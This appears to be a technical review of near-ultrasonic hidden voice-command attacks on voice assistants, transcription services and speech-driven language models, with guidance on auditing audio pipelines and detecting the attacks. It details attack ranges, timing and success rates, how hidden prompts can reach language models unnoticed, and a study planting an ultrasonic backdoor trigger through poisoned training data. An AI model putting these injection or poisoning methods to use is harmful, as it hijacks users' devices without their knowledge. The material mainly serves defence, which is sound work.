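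The range was still growing with power when Roy and colleagues reached the limit of their amplifier, so 30 feet is not a natural limit. The attack worked from outside a house through open windows but failed when the doors and windows were closed. The researchers did not know whether a stronger transmitter would get through walls or glass.

### Through a tabletop

Ultrasound can also travel through furniture. In *SurfingAttack* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a transmitter attached to a table sends vibrations through the tabletop to a phone lying on it. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repeated that attack and compared it with its own version, which corrects for solids carrying some frequencies faster than others. The tests used an iPhone 12 and 13, a Samsung S6 and S24, a Huawei Mate X6 and a Pixel 3.

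Across these phones, the newer method woke the assistant in a median of at least 89.8% of attempts and got complete commands through in at least 82.8%. SurfingAttack's median for waking the assistant was no higher than 74%. Both methods worked every time at distances up to 55 centimetres, so the correction matters mainly on larger tables. The newer method's inventors made this comparison themselves. Whichever method is better, the most important result for exposure is that the Galaxy S24 and the Mate X6, which both went on sale in 2024, responded.

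The range depended considerably on the table's material. On wood, half of the commands still worked at 158 centimetres with the new method and at 110 with SurfingAttack. On medium-density fibreboard, the distances were 113 and 45 centimetres. (The researchers describe plastic as the worst of their five materials, but fibreboard ranks last in their own figures.) Thicker wood also lowered the new method's success rate, from 84% on a 10-millimetre board to about 33% on a 20-millimetre one with the stronger of two signals.

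Objects on the table barely affected the two attacks that travelled through the wood, but they blocked an airborne attack from 50 centimetres, and larger objects blocked it more. For the attacks through the wood, the attacker has to hide a device under the table beforehand and obtain a recording of the owner's voice. Liu and colleagues used a 21 kHz carrier, so a check on the 18–22 kHz band could detect it if the phone's front end lets it through.

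### The victim's own loudspeaker

All these attacks need special equipment near the target, but the near-ultrasonic commands that Xia and colleagues published in 2023 need only the victim's own loudspeaker. This can be in the target device itself (the one-device form) or in another device nearby (the two-device form).

The one-device form has to be quick because an assistant mutes its loudspeaker or turns it down when it detects its wake word, which cuts off the sound carrying the rest of the attack. The team measured the delay before this happens 100 times for each of four assistants. The shortest was 0.77 seconds, for Google Assistant, and the longest was 1.53 seconds, for Siri. A command must therefore fit into 0.77 seconds to work reliably on all four.

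An attacker could open a smart lock this way but would struggle to dictate an email, because long commands don't fit in the time available. "Open the door" fits if it is spoken quickly. On an iPhone, the researchers could dial five digits in English, nine in Chinese and only three in Spanish or French. "Text Sam, I need money" worked in English, but the Spanish version lasted two seconds and failed.

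The victim might also hear the assistant's reply. An iPhone has a separate volume setting for Siri's voice, so a first command can silence Siri without weakening the commands that follow. On the other devices, turning down the reply also makes the attack commands quieter. The two-device form avoids this problem because the target's volume doesn't affect the loudspeaker playing the commands.

| Target | One-device form | Two-device form |
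|---|---|---|
| iPhone 8, X and XR | worked, reply silenced | worked, reply silenced |
| MacBook Air (2017) and Pro (2021) | worked, reply audible | worked, reply silenced |
| Galaxy S8, S9 and A10e | worked, reply audible | worked, reply silenced |
| Echo Dot, first generation | worked, reply audible | worked, reply silenced |
| Dell Inspiron 15 | worked, reply audible | worked, reply audible |
| Apple Watch 3, Pixel 3, Galaxy Tab S4, LG V35 ThinQ, Google Home 1 and 2 | failed | worked, reply silenced |
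| iPhone 6 Plus | failed | failed |

The one-device form worked on 10 of the 17 devices and the two-device form on 16. Where only the one-device form failed, the researchers suspected that the loudspeaker was too weak or too far from the microphone. The successful one-device attacks needed the loudspeaker to be at least 70 to 80% of its maximum volume, depending on the device, so a phone left at low volume is much harder to attack through its own loudspeaker.

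The team measured the farthest distance at which the two-device form succeeded in at least 80% of attempts. The table gives some of these distances in centimetres.

| Loudspeaker | iPhone XR | Galaxy S9 | LG V35 ThinQ | Echo Dot | Google Home 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone XR | 3 | 6 | 50 | 6 | 7 |
| MacBook Pro | 9 | 25 | 130 | 30 | 25 |
| iMac | 13 | 30 | 390 | 50 | 60 |
| Dell laptop | failed | 20 | 300 | 90 | 100 |
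| Echo Dot | 2 | 29 | 320 | 42 | 33 |
| Ford Fusion car audio | 30 | 82 | 320 | 210 | 230 |
| Samsung television | 35 | 80 | 460 | 350 | 320 |

A phone's loudspeaker has to be almost touching most targets to command them, but a television can command a smart speaker from across a living room. The LG phone is an outlier, responding from about 4 to 15 times as far away as the Galaxy S9, depending on the loudspeaker. When used as the transmitter, it failed against every target because its loudspeaker is weak above 16 kHz.

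Some of the paper's other results may not apply to other phones, because they came from tests on an LG ThinQ, which was unusually susceptible. It was the target in the smart-lock demonstration with the iMac. To command a Galaxy S9, the iMac would have had to be within 30 centimetres, and to command an iPhone XR, within 13. The team also used an LG ThinQ as the target in its two-device experiments on noise and direction, with an iPhone XR as the loudspeaker 25 centimetres away. No other target in the distance measurements responded reliably to that iPhone from more than 8 centimetres.

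Xia and colleagues say the Echo, Google Home and Cortana can be commanded from farther away because they don't check whose voice says the wake word. Siri and Google's phone assistant do, and a distorted wake word is more likely to fail that check. This explanation fits most of the table, though not the LG phone, which ran Google's assistant. The check was far from strict, at least in 2017. When Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice, 35 of 89 other synthetic voices could wake it.

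### Noise in the room and in the soundtrack

Background noise makes hidden commands harder to recognize, as it does other speech. The results below show the share of complete commands that worked. Zhang and colleagues sent "Turn on airplane mode" to an Apple Watch from their ultrasonic loudspeaker, and Xia and colleagues used "Turn down the volume" with ordinary phones.

| Setting | Ultrasonic loudspeaker, Apple Watch | One-device form, iPhone XR | Two-device form, iPhone XR to LG phone |
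|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom, 30 dB | not tested | 100% | 100% |
| Office, about 60 dB | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Café, about 70 dB | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Street, 75–85 dB | 30% | not tested | not tested |

Noise interferes less with wake words than with longer commands because wake words are short. The Apple Watch still woke in 90% of attempts at street noise levels. In the tabletop tests, Liu and colleagues got 82% of commands through to an iPhone 13 at the loudest noise level they tried. A quiet bedroom or office offers no protection. Even a busy café only lowers the odds of success, and an attacker who can repeat the command may need to succeed only once.

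Other sound in the same track as the hidden command disrupts it more. Xia and colleagues mixed commands with white noise at four levels and repeated each attack 100 times. At the highest level, the one-device form of the attack never worked, and the two-device form delivered 30% of its commands. They explain that loud noise from a loudspeaker very close to the microphone triggers the automatic gain control, which turns everything down. White noise is only a stand-in for music, but the result explains why they placed their signals in silent passages. Some compressed audio formats also remove the signal before it reaches a loudspeaker.

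### Alexa and the public record of the flaw

McKee and Noever (2023), in *NUANCE*, tested near-ultrasonic versions of 50 spoken requests on one assistant, Alexa. They played the requests, such as questions about the weather and film quotations, from a phone to nearby second- and third-generation Echo Dots. Alexa handled all 50 original recordings. It carried out 29 of the near-ultrasonic versions (58%), reacted to 13 (26%) without doing what the clip asked, and did not react to the other 8 (16%). In five of the 13 cases, it acted on a wrong command.

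The researchers give one outcome for each request, so 58% is the share of requests that worked, not the chance that a given request works on any one try. They could not explain why results differed between requests, but suspected that some combinations of syllables survive the process better than others. In some experiments, children under 14 found the sound disturbing, which is consistent with the hearing measurements.

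The finding entered the public catalogue of security flaws on 24 May 2023. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-33248* (2023) covers one version of the Alexa software on second- and third-generation Echo Dots and commands between 16 and 22 kHz. The software version is probably just the one on the tested devices, since the cause lies in the microphone hardware. A CVE number identifies a reported flaw, which the manufacturer may not have confirmed. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as 7.6 out of 10, which counts as high, in its *CVE-2023-33248* (2023).

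McKee and Noever also raised the problem with the US Federal Communications Commission, which was then working on the Cyber Trust Mark, a security label for connected devices. According to CE Pro's *Voice Assistants Susceptible to ‘Silent’ Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* (2023), they urged the commission to bring the industry together on the problem. The article reports that Alexa acknowledged 86% of the clips, although the researchers' own counts add up to 84%.

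Neither the database entries nor the article includes a reply from Amazon, and no public statement from the company has turned up elsewhere. *Acoustic Cybersecurity*, a second paper by McKee and Noever (2023), described the flaw as unpatched. Amazon may have changed something since then without announcing it, so Echo Dot owners have no good evidence about whether the flaw has been fixed.

The abstract of that second paper also reports the longest range in this literature, more than 100 feet. The demonstration used a Bluetooth link to bone-conduction speakers in the same box as the Alexa device, so the radio signal seems to have covered the distance and the sound travelled only a short way. In their conclusion, the researchers cite the same demonstration for a range of over 15 centimetres, which is more plausible for the sound itself.

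All these results come from experiments. Fortune (2018) reported on several kinds of hidden command and called the work an academic exercise at that stage. Laboratory tests cannot show whether anyone has used the method maliciously since then.

### Dictation, meetings and language models

A transcription service is in some ways an easier target than a voice assistant. It usually has no wake word or voice check, and it doesn't mute a loudspeaker when it starts to listen. It may also accept an imperfect sentence that an assistant would reject.

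During a Microsoft Teams meeting, McKee and Noever played a near-ultrasonic request about three feet from a laptop, asking for a meeting to be added to a calendar. Teams' automatic transcription turned it into text, with guesses at the words where the audio was unclear. In another demonstration, an iPhone 8 sent the words "Define ultrasound" to an iPhone 11, where the ChatGPT app took them as dictation and answered. These single demonstrations show that the method can work, but without error rates, they don't show how often it does.

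Ling and colleagues reported better measurements in 2026. Their long spoken prompts reached speech-driven language models with word error rates of 0.021 to 0.043, or roughly two to four mistakes per hundred words. In their listening test, 32 people could not tell audio with the hidden speech from audio without it.

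## Following a recording from microphone to transcript

Whether a hidden command becomes text depends on which frequencies pass through each stage between the microphone and the recogniser. An auditor can list the stages in order and note the highest frequency each one lets through. After any stage, the lowest of these limits so far is the highest frequency that can remain from the original sound, because later stages cannot restore what earlier ones removed. For example, a 48 kHz file made from an ordinary telephone call can hold sound up to 24 kHz but contains nothing from the caller above 4 kHz.

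The audit has to follow both the command that the microphone recovered and the high-band residue, which is whatever remains of the original carrier and sidebands in the digital recording. The command lies below about 6 kHz, in the same range as ordinary speech, so every stage has to preserve it. Most stages don't need to preserve the residue, so a typical pipeline removes this evidence of the ultrasonic signal while still delivering the command.

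### Three inputs, stage by stage

The table below compares two carrier attacks with a shifted file. Both carriers carry speech up to 6 kHz. The 30 kHz carrier has both sidebands, and the 16 kHz carrier has only the upper one, as in the attack by Xia and colleagues. The shifted file is an upload sampled at 48 kHz in which software has moved speech to 18–22 kHz. The recording device filters at 20 kHz and samples at 48 kHz.

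| Stage | 30 kHz carrier | 16 kHz carrier | Shifted file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving signal | 24–36 kHz | 16–22 kHz | 18–22 kHz |
| Microphone and amplifier | add speech below 6 kHz | add speech below 6 kHz | not involved |
| Analogue filter | speech remains | speech and 16–20 kHz remain | not involved |
| Sampling at 48 kHz | no change | no change | already digital |
| Noise suppression, if any | speech probably remains | speech probably remains, residue uncertain | uncertain |
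| Opus codec at its widest setting, if any | speech remains | speech and 16–20 kHz remain | 18–20 kHz remains |
| Proper resampling to 16 kHz | speech remains | speech remains | nothing remains |
| Spectral features | those of speech | those of speech | those of silence |
| Transcript | the command | the command | no words, or invented ones |

Only the carrier attacks put the command in the transcript, because only they pass through a microphone, which accidentally demodulates the signal. Digital processing is almost perfectly linear, so it does not demodulate the shifted file.

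Analogue filters weaken sound gradually around their cutoff, so some energy between 20 and 22 kHz may also survive. The phone's own software may then reduce the recording from 48 kHz to 16 kHz before passing it to an app that requested 16 kHz audio. A check inside that app would find the high band empty even during an attack.

Noise suppression is the hardest stage to predict. OpenAI's *Create client secret* describes an optional filter in the company's live voice interface that cleans audio before it reaches the speech detector or the model. The operator can set the filter for close or distant microphones and adjust its strength. Google Cloud, by contrast, advises users of its transcription service to turn off automatic gain control and noise reduction, because the latter usually makes recognition less accurate. Neither company describes what such processing does above 16 kHz. Many suppressors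 target steady background sound, so they could remove the carrier, which is steady, and keep the recovered command. An operator can test this by recording the same harmless high tone with the suppressor on and off.

### The rates that recognisers use

Most speech recognisers use audio sampled at 16 kHz, which cannot hold frequencies above 8 kHz. *Robust Assamese Speech Recognition through Controlled Fine-Tuning of Whisper Models* (2026) gives this rate for most speech models, including OpenAI's Whisper. The researchers had to convert all their training recordings from 48 kHz.

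Whisper then reduces the audio further. *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026) describes the standard procedure. Whisper takes a 25-millisecond piece of audio every 10 milliseconds, computes its spectrum and adds up the energy in 80 overlapping bands. The centres of the bands are evenly spaced on the mel scale, which imitates how people perceive pitch:

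$$\text{mel}(f) = 2595\log_{10}\left(1+\frac{f}{700}\right)$$

On this scale, 4 kHz is about three-quarters of the way from zero to 8 kHz, so about 60 of the 80 bands cover the lower half of the spectrum. The model receives 80 numbers for each of the 3,000 moments in a 30-second window, and none of them represents sound above 8 kHz.

The published rates for other systems in use in 2026 are similar.

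| System | Audio it accepts | Highest frequency it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 16 kHz | 8 kHz |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | any rate, converted to 16 kHz | 8 kHz |
| OpenAI live voice, uncompressed | 24 kHz | 12 kHz |
| OpenAI live voice, telephone format | 8 kHz | 4 kHz |
| Google Cloud Speech-to-Text | 16 kHz recommended, 8 kHz for telephone audio | 8 kHz or 4 kHz |
| Amazon Transcribe | 8 kHz, or 16 to 48 kHz | probably 8 kHz |

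A service can accept audio at a higher sample rate than it uses internally. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* states that Gemini's input is natively 16 kHz and that the server resamples anything else. AWS's *Data input and output* gives an upper limit of 48,000 Hz for Amazon Transcribe, but the *Amazon Transcribe FAQs* describes a choice between models for 8 kHz and 16 kHz audio, so a 48 kHz upload probably loses everything above 8 kHz inside the service. Such conversions are routine, since most high-end microphones record at 44.1 or 48 kHz, according to AWS, which recommends 16 kHz. Microsoft also describes 16 kHz as normally adequate for speech.

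OpenAI's newest transcription models are harder to audit because OpenAI's *Transcription* doesn't give the sample rate they work at. It recommends gpt-transcribe for finished recordings and gpt-live-transcribe for live audio, and announces that the hosted version of Whisper will shut down on 26 February 2027. An operator who converts recordings to 16 kHz before uploading them doesn't need to know the new models' rate, because the uploaded file has nothing above 8 kHz. Any check of the high band then has to come before that conversion.

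OpenAI says its live voice model works directly from the audio, while a separate model produces the transcript, which is only a guide to how the live model interpreted the audio. A hidden command could therefore affect the answer without appearing correctly in the transcript, and a filter that checks only the transcript might miss it.

### Codecs and file formats

A codec compresses audio for storage or transmission, often by discarding parts that listeners are unlikely to miss. Compression before the loudspeaker may remove the attack signal, but compression after the microphone removes only the residue, because the recovered command is in frequencies that every speech codec has to keep.

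Telephone codecs remove the whole near-ultrasonic band. G.711, the standard codec for digital telephone calls, and AMR narrowband, which mobile networks use, both sample at 8 kHz, so neither can carry frequencies above 4 kHz. Traditional telephone speech stops at about 3.4 kHz. Google Cloud lists a 16 kHz sampling rate for AMR wideband, which allows frequencies up to 8 kHz, but the codec keeps speech only up to about 7 kHz.

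Opus, a common codec for internet calls, can preserve part of the band. Google Cloud accepts Opus audio at 8, 12, 16, 24 and 48 kHz. The Opus specification, RFC 6716, sets the corresponding audio cutoffs at 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 kHz. Even at 48 kHz, Opus discards everything from 20 to 22 kHz, half of the band in question. An Opus encoder can also switch to a lower cutoff when the connection is slow, so the same calling app may preserve an 18 kHz tone only some of the time.

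Xia and colleagues tested how compression affects the attacker's audio file. They saved their near-ultrasonic commands as WAV and AIFF, which keep the audio intact, and as MP3, AAC and WMA at 128 kilobits per second. They played each file through the target device's own loudspeaker.

| Format | Siri devices | Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana devices |
|---|---|---|
| WAV, AIFF | worked | worked |
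| AAC | worked | worked |
| MP3, WMA | failed | worked |

The Siri column leaves out the iPhone 6 Plus, which resisted the commands in every format. The researchers got the same results when one device attacked another.

Their explanation is that MP3 and WMA remove sound above 16 kHz and that Siri needs more of the speech band than the other assistants. This can't be quite right, because the carrier was at 16 kHz and the speech above it, so a complete cut at 16 kHz would have left no command for any assistant. Some of the signal must have survived in the compressed files, enough for assistants that need only 4 kHz of speech but not for Siri, which needed 6 kHz. The paper includes no spectra of those files. Encoders also differ in the frequency above which they remove sound, so a video platform cannot assume that converting uploads to MP3 makes them safe.

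The results don't cover compressing a recording after an attack, which is the usual situation for a transcription service. Amazon Transcribe, for example, accepts MP3 uploads. An MP3 of a successful attack would still contain the command, possibly without any residue. The file's sampling rate doesn't show whether the audio was ever compressed, because a program can convert an MP3 into a 48 kHz WAV file.

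### What a recogniser does with an emptied file

After proper resampling to 16 kHz, the shifted file is silent or nearly silent. The correct transcript is empty, but a recogniser may still produce text. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested Whisper on recordings of noises and natural sounds without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of the inputs. The text was often a repeated acknowledgement, a phrase typical of subtitles, a filler word, a note of applause or an imitation of an animal noise.

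That test used audible sounds rather than digital silence, so its percentage does not apply directly to an emptied file. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) comes a little closer, because 42 of its 1,810 test clips without speech are room tone, the faint background sound of a quiet room. It describes invented sentences as a common fault on speechless audio in general. The fault is much rarer in recordings of people talking. The paper cites an earlier test on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech by people with language difficulties, in which about 1% of transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. These were more common in transcripts of speakers who paused for longer, which suggests that silence makes the problem worse.

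Developers can reduce the invented text. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a modified model that produces over 80% less of it on non-speech audio, with no loss of accuracy on speech. A voice activity detector, which finds the parts of a recording that contain speech, can also keep silent stretches from reaching the recogniser. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations* compiles a list of the most common invented outputs so that a program can delete them.

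The newer models need the same tests. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) tells customers to check how the models handle empty audio. Customers can also supply a list of names and terms likely to occur in a recording, and OpenAI tells them to check whether any of these appear in the transcript when nobody said them.

If the service returns a sentence for a shifted file, that is therefore not evidence that the recogniser understood the hidden speech. The tester should look for the hidden words and compare the result with transcripts of a silent file of the same length and format. The hidden words must not appear in the prompt or the list of hints, since the model might copy them.

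### When resampling goes wrong

The discussion of the shifted file so far assumes a proper conversion to 16 kHz. A converter has to remove everything above 8 kHz before it reduces the number of samples, so ISIP's speech-processing tutorial *Downsampling* makes filtering the first step. The simplest faulty converter skips the filter and turns 48 kHz audio into 16 kHz audio by keeping every third sample.

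The high frequencies then reappear as lower ones. At 16,000 samples a second, an 18 kHz tone completes one and an eighth cycles between samples. A 2 kHz tone completes an eighth of a cycle in the same time. The extra whole cycle leaves no mark on the samples, so the two tones produce identical numbers. In general, a tone at frequency $f$ appears at

$$f_{\text{alias}} = |f - n f_s|$$

where $f_s$ is the new sampling rate and $n$ is the whole number that brings the result down to $f_s/2$ or less. For 18 to 22 kHz and a rate of 16 kHz, $n$ is 1, and the band lands on 2 to 6 kHz. That is in the middle of the speech range and takes up more than a third of Whisper's frequency bands.

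A shifted file that passes through such a converter is no longer silent, but its speech is usually at the wrong frequencies. PyRIT's default shift is 20 kHz, so a speech component at 1 kHz would be at 21 kHz in the file and at 5 kHz after conversion. Every component would be 4 kHz too high, which destroys the harmonic pattern of a voice, and a recogniser would probably find no words. No study appears to have tested this. The displacement also depends on the shift and the sampling rates, so an operator should repair the converter rather than rely on the output being garbled.

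In a microphone recording, the folded residue lands on top of the recovered command and may interfere with recognition.

Averaging the samples is a common shortcut between these extremes. CompositeVoice, a software library for voice applications, reduces 48 kHz audio to 16 kHz by averaging short runs of samples. Its documentation warns that this may cause aliasing in music or complex audio but calls the result acceptable for speech. That is reasonable for ordinary speech, which has little energy at very high frequencies, but it is a poor assumption for audio from a stranger who may have put a strong signal there. Averaging three samples weakens an 18 kHz tone by only 17 dB and a 22 kHz tone by only 10 dB.

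Slow resampling gives developers a reason to take shortcuts. In the forum post *Change sample rate for pre-trained BrowserFft model*, a user who wanted to recognize commands on a very small computer complained that resampling always took about 600 milliseconds, too slow for live use.

This fault has occurred in GStreamer, a toolkit that many Linux programs use to process audio and video. In the bug report *audioresample doesn't do anti aliasing*, Lefebvre (2006) pointed out that GStreamer's standard resampler had no anti-aliasing filter. According to GNOME Bugzilla, a second user reported the problem more than two years later, and a maintainer confirmed it in October 2008. The second user also suggested placing a separate low-pass filter ahead of the resampler as a workaround. The developers marked the fault as fixed that November.

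A program may resample audio well on one path and poorly on another, so one good result is not enough. In the 3D animation program Blender, a user heard a high-pitched noise after importing 48 kHz audio, and the discussion in *High pitch sound artifact on import of 48k audio* traced it to aliasing. A developer first replied that exported sound went through a high-quality resampler. This was true of one export route but not of normal animation rendering, and the developer accepted the bug and fixed it. None of these reports involves a hidden command or a current cloud transcription service.

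### A tone test for the resampler

An operator can detect the fault with a few steady tones. The test file is a 48 kHz WAV with a 1 kHz tone followed by tones at 18, 19, 21 and 22 kHz, all equally strong. Each tone should last at least a second and fade in and out, because an abrupt start produces a click that spreads across the whole spectrum. The operator feeds the file directly to the converter and looks at a spectrogram of the output. Because this requires no loudspeaker, nobody has to hear the tones and loudspeaker distortion can't affect the result.

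| Test tone | False tone in 16 kHz output | False tone in 24 kHz output | Reduction from averaging three samples (16 kHz output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 kHz | 2 kHz | 6 kHz | 17 dB |
| 19 kHz | 3 kHz | 5 kHz | 14 dB |
| 21 kHz | 5 kHz | 3 kHz | 11 dB |
| 22 kHz | 6 kHz | 2 kHz | 10 dB |

The 1 kHz tone should come through at its original strength, which confirms that the converter is passing audio. After that, the output should be silent. As a working limit, any false tone should be at least 60 dB weaker than the 1 kHz tone, a factor of 1,000 in amplitude. A converter that only drops samples will leave the false tones at full strength, and one that averages samples will weaken them by roughly the amounts in the last column.

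The 24 kHz column applies to audio for OpenAI's live interface. The false tones fall in the same range but in reverse order, because the frequencies fold down from 24 kHz. The test needs repeating with a 44.1 kHz file and on every route into the system, such as uploads, browser microphones and telephone calls, because each may use different software.

This method doesn't work on a conversion inside a hosted service, where the operator sees only the transcript. It is safer to convert the audio first with software that has passed the test. Google Cloud recommends recording at 16 kHz where possible and otherwise sending audio at its original rate, because resampling can reduce accuracy. An operator who follows this advice and sends 48 kHz recordings unconverted relies on Google's converter. There is no evidence that the converter is faulty, but outsiders can't inspect it.

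### Recognisers that use the high band

A few recognisers keep the high band. The speech-command model in the forum post, for example, accepts audio only at 44.1 kHz. A model trained on recordings at that rate may learn to respond to ultrasound directly, even if the microphone doesn't recover speech from it.

*Can You Hear It?* (Koffas, Conti and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a backdoor attack. The attacker slips altered examples into a model's training data so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger in this study was a wordless 21 kHz tone lasting between 20 milliseconds and a second. The researchers added it to recordings of single spoken words and changed the recordings' labels to "on" or "off".

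They trained three small neural networks on a public set of such recordings, using either 10 or 30 words. Eighty altered training examples made up 0.59% of the smaller set or 0.21% of the larger one. With less than 0.5% of the training data altered, short triggers spread across the recording could succeed more than 99% of the time. Longer triggers worked well on some networks with only 20 altered examples. The network that used an attention mechanism to weigh different moments in the recording was harder to attack than the other two.

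The backdoor had little effect on ordinary accuracy, so measuring that accuracy would do little to reveal it. On the ten-word set, the smaller of the two convolutional networks was 90.13% accurate without the backdoor and 90.14% accurate with 80 altered examples. The largest drop was from 95.14% to 93.52%, in the larger convolutional network on the 30-word set.

The attack was weaker over the air. Koffas and colleagues put an altered model in an app on a Huawei P9 Lite phone and played a one-second trigger from a laptop and from inexpensive home-cinema loudspeakers. In a silent room, the attack success rate with the laptop was high only when the phone was right beside it, but with the loudspeakers it stayed above 80% at distances up to a metre. When somebody spoke at the same time, the trigger was usually too weak to change the model's answer.

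The training data may have made the backdoor unusually easy to learn. The researchers converted the original recordings from 16 kHz to 44.1 kHz to make room for the trigger. The clean examples therefore had almost nothing above 8 kHz, where the trigger was the only strong signal. Real 44.1 kHz recordings contain some noise and other sound at those frequencies. The researchers also mention a faint click at the start of the trigger when they played it loudly. The networks may have learned partly from this click, which would have had energy at lower frequencies.

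Koffas and colleagues expect a low-pass filter or a sampling rate below about 40 kHz to stop the attack, and proper resampling to 16 kHz does remove a 21 kHz tone. But they did not test a filter, and some of the click could pass through it. An operator who uses a model trained at 44.1 kHz can compare its output for the same recordings with and without a harmless 21 kHz tone, fading the tone in to avoid a click.

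Later backdoor research has largely moved away from ultrasound. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) reviews backdoors triggered by added noise, a change in speaking speed, the acoustics of a particular room or the character of a speaker's voice. Voice activity detection can block a trigger that is separate from the speech, such as an environmental sound, but no filter can let the voice through and still block a trigger that is part of it.

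## Measuring energy above 18 kHz before transcription

The simplest screen for hidden commands measures how much energy a recording has between 18 and 22 kHz and compares it with what the same device records in a quiet room. It needs little computing power and no training data, and it can run on live audio. But it detects the high-frequency residue, not the command itself, so its value depends on whether the recorder kept that residue and on what else nearby makes sound at those frequencies.

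### The procedure

The program works through six steps:

1. Take the audio at the rate at which the device recorded it, before any resampling, noise suppression or compression.
2. Cut it into short overlapping windows and fade the ends of each one.
3. Apply an FFT to each window.
4. Add up the energy in the bins from 18 to 22 kHz.
5. Compare the sum with the device's quiet level in that band.
6. Flag the recording if the sum stays above a threshold for long enough.

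At 48 kHz, a window of 1,024 samples lasts 21.3 milliseconds and the bins are 46.9 Hz apart. Bin 384 is at 18 kHz and bin 469 is just below 22 kHz, so the band holds about 85 bins. If $X_k$ is the FFT result in bin $k$, the rise above the quiet level in decibels is

$$R = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_{k=384}^{469}|X_k|^2}{E_{\text{quiet}}}$$

where $E_{\text{quiet}}$ is the median of the same sum over many windows recorded in a quiet room. The median works better than the mean because one slammed door during calibration hardly changes it.

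Steady electronic noise rarely triggers the check. Adding up 85 bins averages out most of its randomness, so $R$ typically varies by less than 1 dB from window to window. With a threshold of 10 dB, for example, nearly everything that triggers the check is a real sound or electrical interference.

The sum is less sensitive to a faint tone. A tone with as much energy as all the noise in the band raises $R$ by only 3 dB, but it stands about 17 dB above the noise in its own bin. The program should therefore also check the strongest single bin, using a separate threshold because noise alone usually raises one of the 85 bins 6 or 7 dB above the average. The sum is still necessary because a command on a 16 kHz carrier puts only the part of the speech between 2 and 6 kHz in the band, without a steady tone.

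An Android app from 2018 is the closest published precedent. Zeppelzauer, Ringot and Taurer (2018), in *SoniControl*, describe a "firewall" that warns users when devices nearby exchange data by near-ultrasound. They rejected a plain energy measurement because loud audible sounds also extend into the band. Their program filters out the audible frequencies, computes FFT spectra and normalises each one to suppress broadband noise. It stores several seconds of spectra, for example ten, and takes the median at each frequency as a model of the surroundings. It then compares each new spectrum with the model using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in its usual form is

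$$D = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the current share of the band's energy in bin $k$, and $q_k$ is that bin's share in the background. $D$ is zero when the two spectra have the same shape and grows when energy concentrates at frequencies that were quiet in the background. $D$ barely changes when an even hiss gets louder.

Zeppelzauer and colleagues set their threshold at 0.5 and give the range of the divergence as 0 to 1. The usual form of the divergence has no upper limit, so anyone using it with the 0.5 threshold has to rescale first. The app detected four commercial data-over-sound systems and used at most 15% of the processor on a Samsung Galaxy S5. The three-page paper gives no false alarm or miss rates, and none of the test signals was a hidden voice command.

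If the background model keeps updating, any sound that fills more than half of the stored period becomes the background. With a ten-second store, this takes only five seconds, and the long prompts in Ling and colleagues' experiments could last longer than that. The program should therefore stop updating the model while a flag is active.

Uploaded files have no calibration because the operator doesn't know which device made them. A file's quietest windows can substitute for calibration, unless a carrier runs through the whole file.

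### Window shape and persistence

Cutting a recording into windows creates abrupt edges, which the FFT represents as energy spread across the whole spectrum, an effect called spectral leakage. In a 1,024-sample window whose ends are not faded, a 1 kHz tone can leave energy between 18 and 22 kHz only about 40 dB below the tone. If a voice close to the microphone is 70 dB stronger than the band's quiet level, this leakage alone raises $R$ by about 30 dB, making every loud vowel look like an attack.

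Fading the ends of each window reduces leakage by an amount that depends on the shape of the fade. *SmartAttack* (2025), which describes a smartwatch that receives near-ultrasonic data, uses overlapping Hamming windows. A Hamming window doesn't fade quite to zero. In the same example, its leakage is roughly 55 dB below the tone, still enough to raise $R$ by 15 dB. A Hann window does reach zero at both ends, and its leakage this far from the tone is weaker than a 16-bit recording can represent. This makes it the better choice when loud speech is so far below the band of interest in frequency. Because a Hann window gives less weight to sound near its edges, successive windows should overlap by half, which gives a new result every 10.7 milliseconds.

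Longer windows separate steady tones from noise more clearly. In *Privacy Threats through Ultrasonic Side Channels on Mobile Devices*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2017) reverse-engineered phone apps that listen for near-ultrasonic beacons, coded tones that identify a shop or an advertisement. One app analysed 4,096 samples at a time and another 4,410, both at 44.1 kHz, or about a tenth of a second. Both used the Goertzel algorithm, which measures a single chosen frequency with little computation. That suits a receiver whose beacon frequencies are known in advance, but a screening program needs the FFT because the carrier frequency is unknown. A 4,096-sample window could be used to check anything the shorter window detects.

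The program also needs a rule for how long the energy must last. *SonicPACT* (2020), a method for estimating the distance between two phones for contact tracing, uses 100-millisecond pulses. A click or a single jingle of keys is often shorter. A command that attacks a phone through its own loudspeaker, however, has to fit into about 770 milliseconds. A reasonable starting rule is to flag the audio if at least half of the windows in any 300 milliseconds exceed the threshold. A running median, which Zeppelzauer and colleagues used for the same purpose, is nearly the same rule.

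Requiring continuous energy above 18 kHz would be a mistake. A carrier inside that band is present throughout the command, even between words, but with a 16 kHz carrier, the energy above 18 kHz comes and goes with the higher speech frequencies and may be weak during vowels.

Starting the measurement at 16 kHz would include that carrier but also more ordinary sound, so it is better to measure 16–18 kHz separately, with its own quiet level. Ling and colleagues used signals from 17 to 22 kHz, which also extend below the usual band.

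### Getting audio that still has the band

The check has to run before the audio is converted to the recogniser's input rate, usually 16 kHz. On a phone, this means requesting 44.1 or 48 kHz audio from the operating system and downsampling it afterwards. A check on a server is useful only if the phone sends the audio at its original rate, without a codec that discards frequencies above 18 kHz.

Which audio source the phone uses can also affect the measurement. Android's near-ultrasound requirements cover two sources, one for voice recognition and one for unprocessed sound. Phones that declare support must record a 19 kHz test tone at least 50 dB above the noise in the band from 18.5 to 20 kHz. The requirements set no standard between 20 and 22 kHz.

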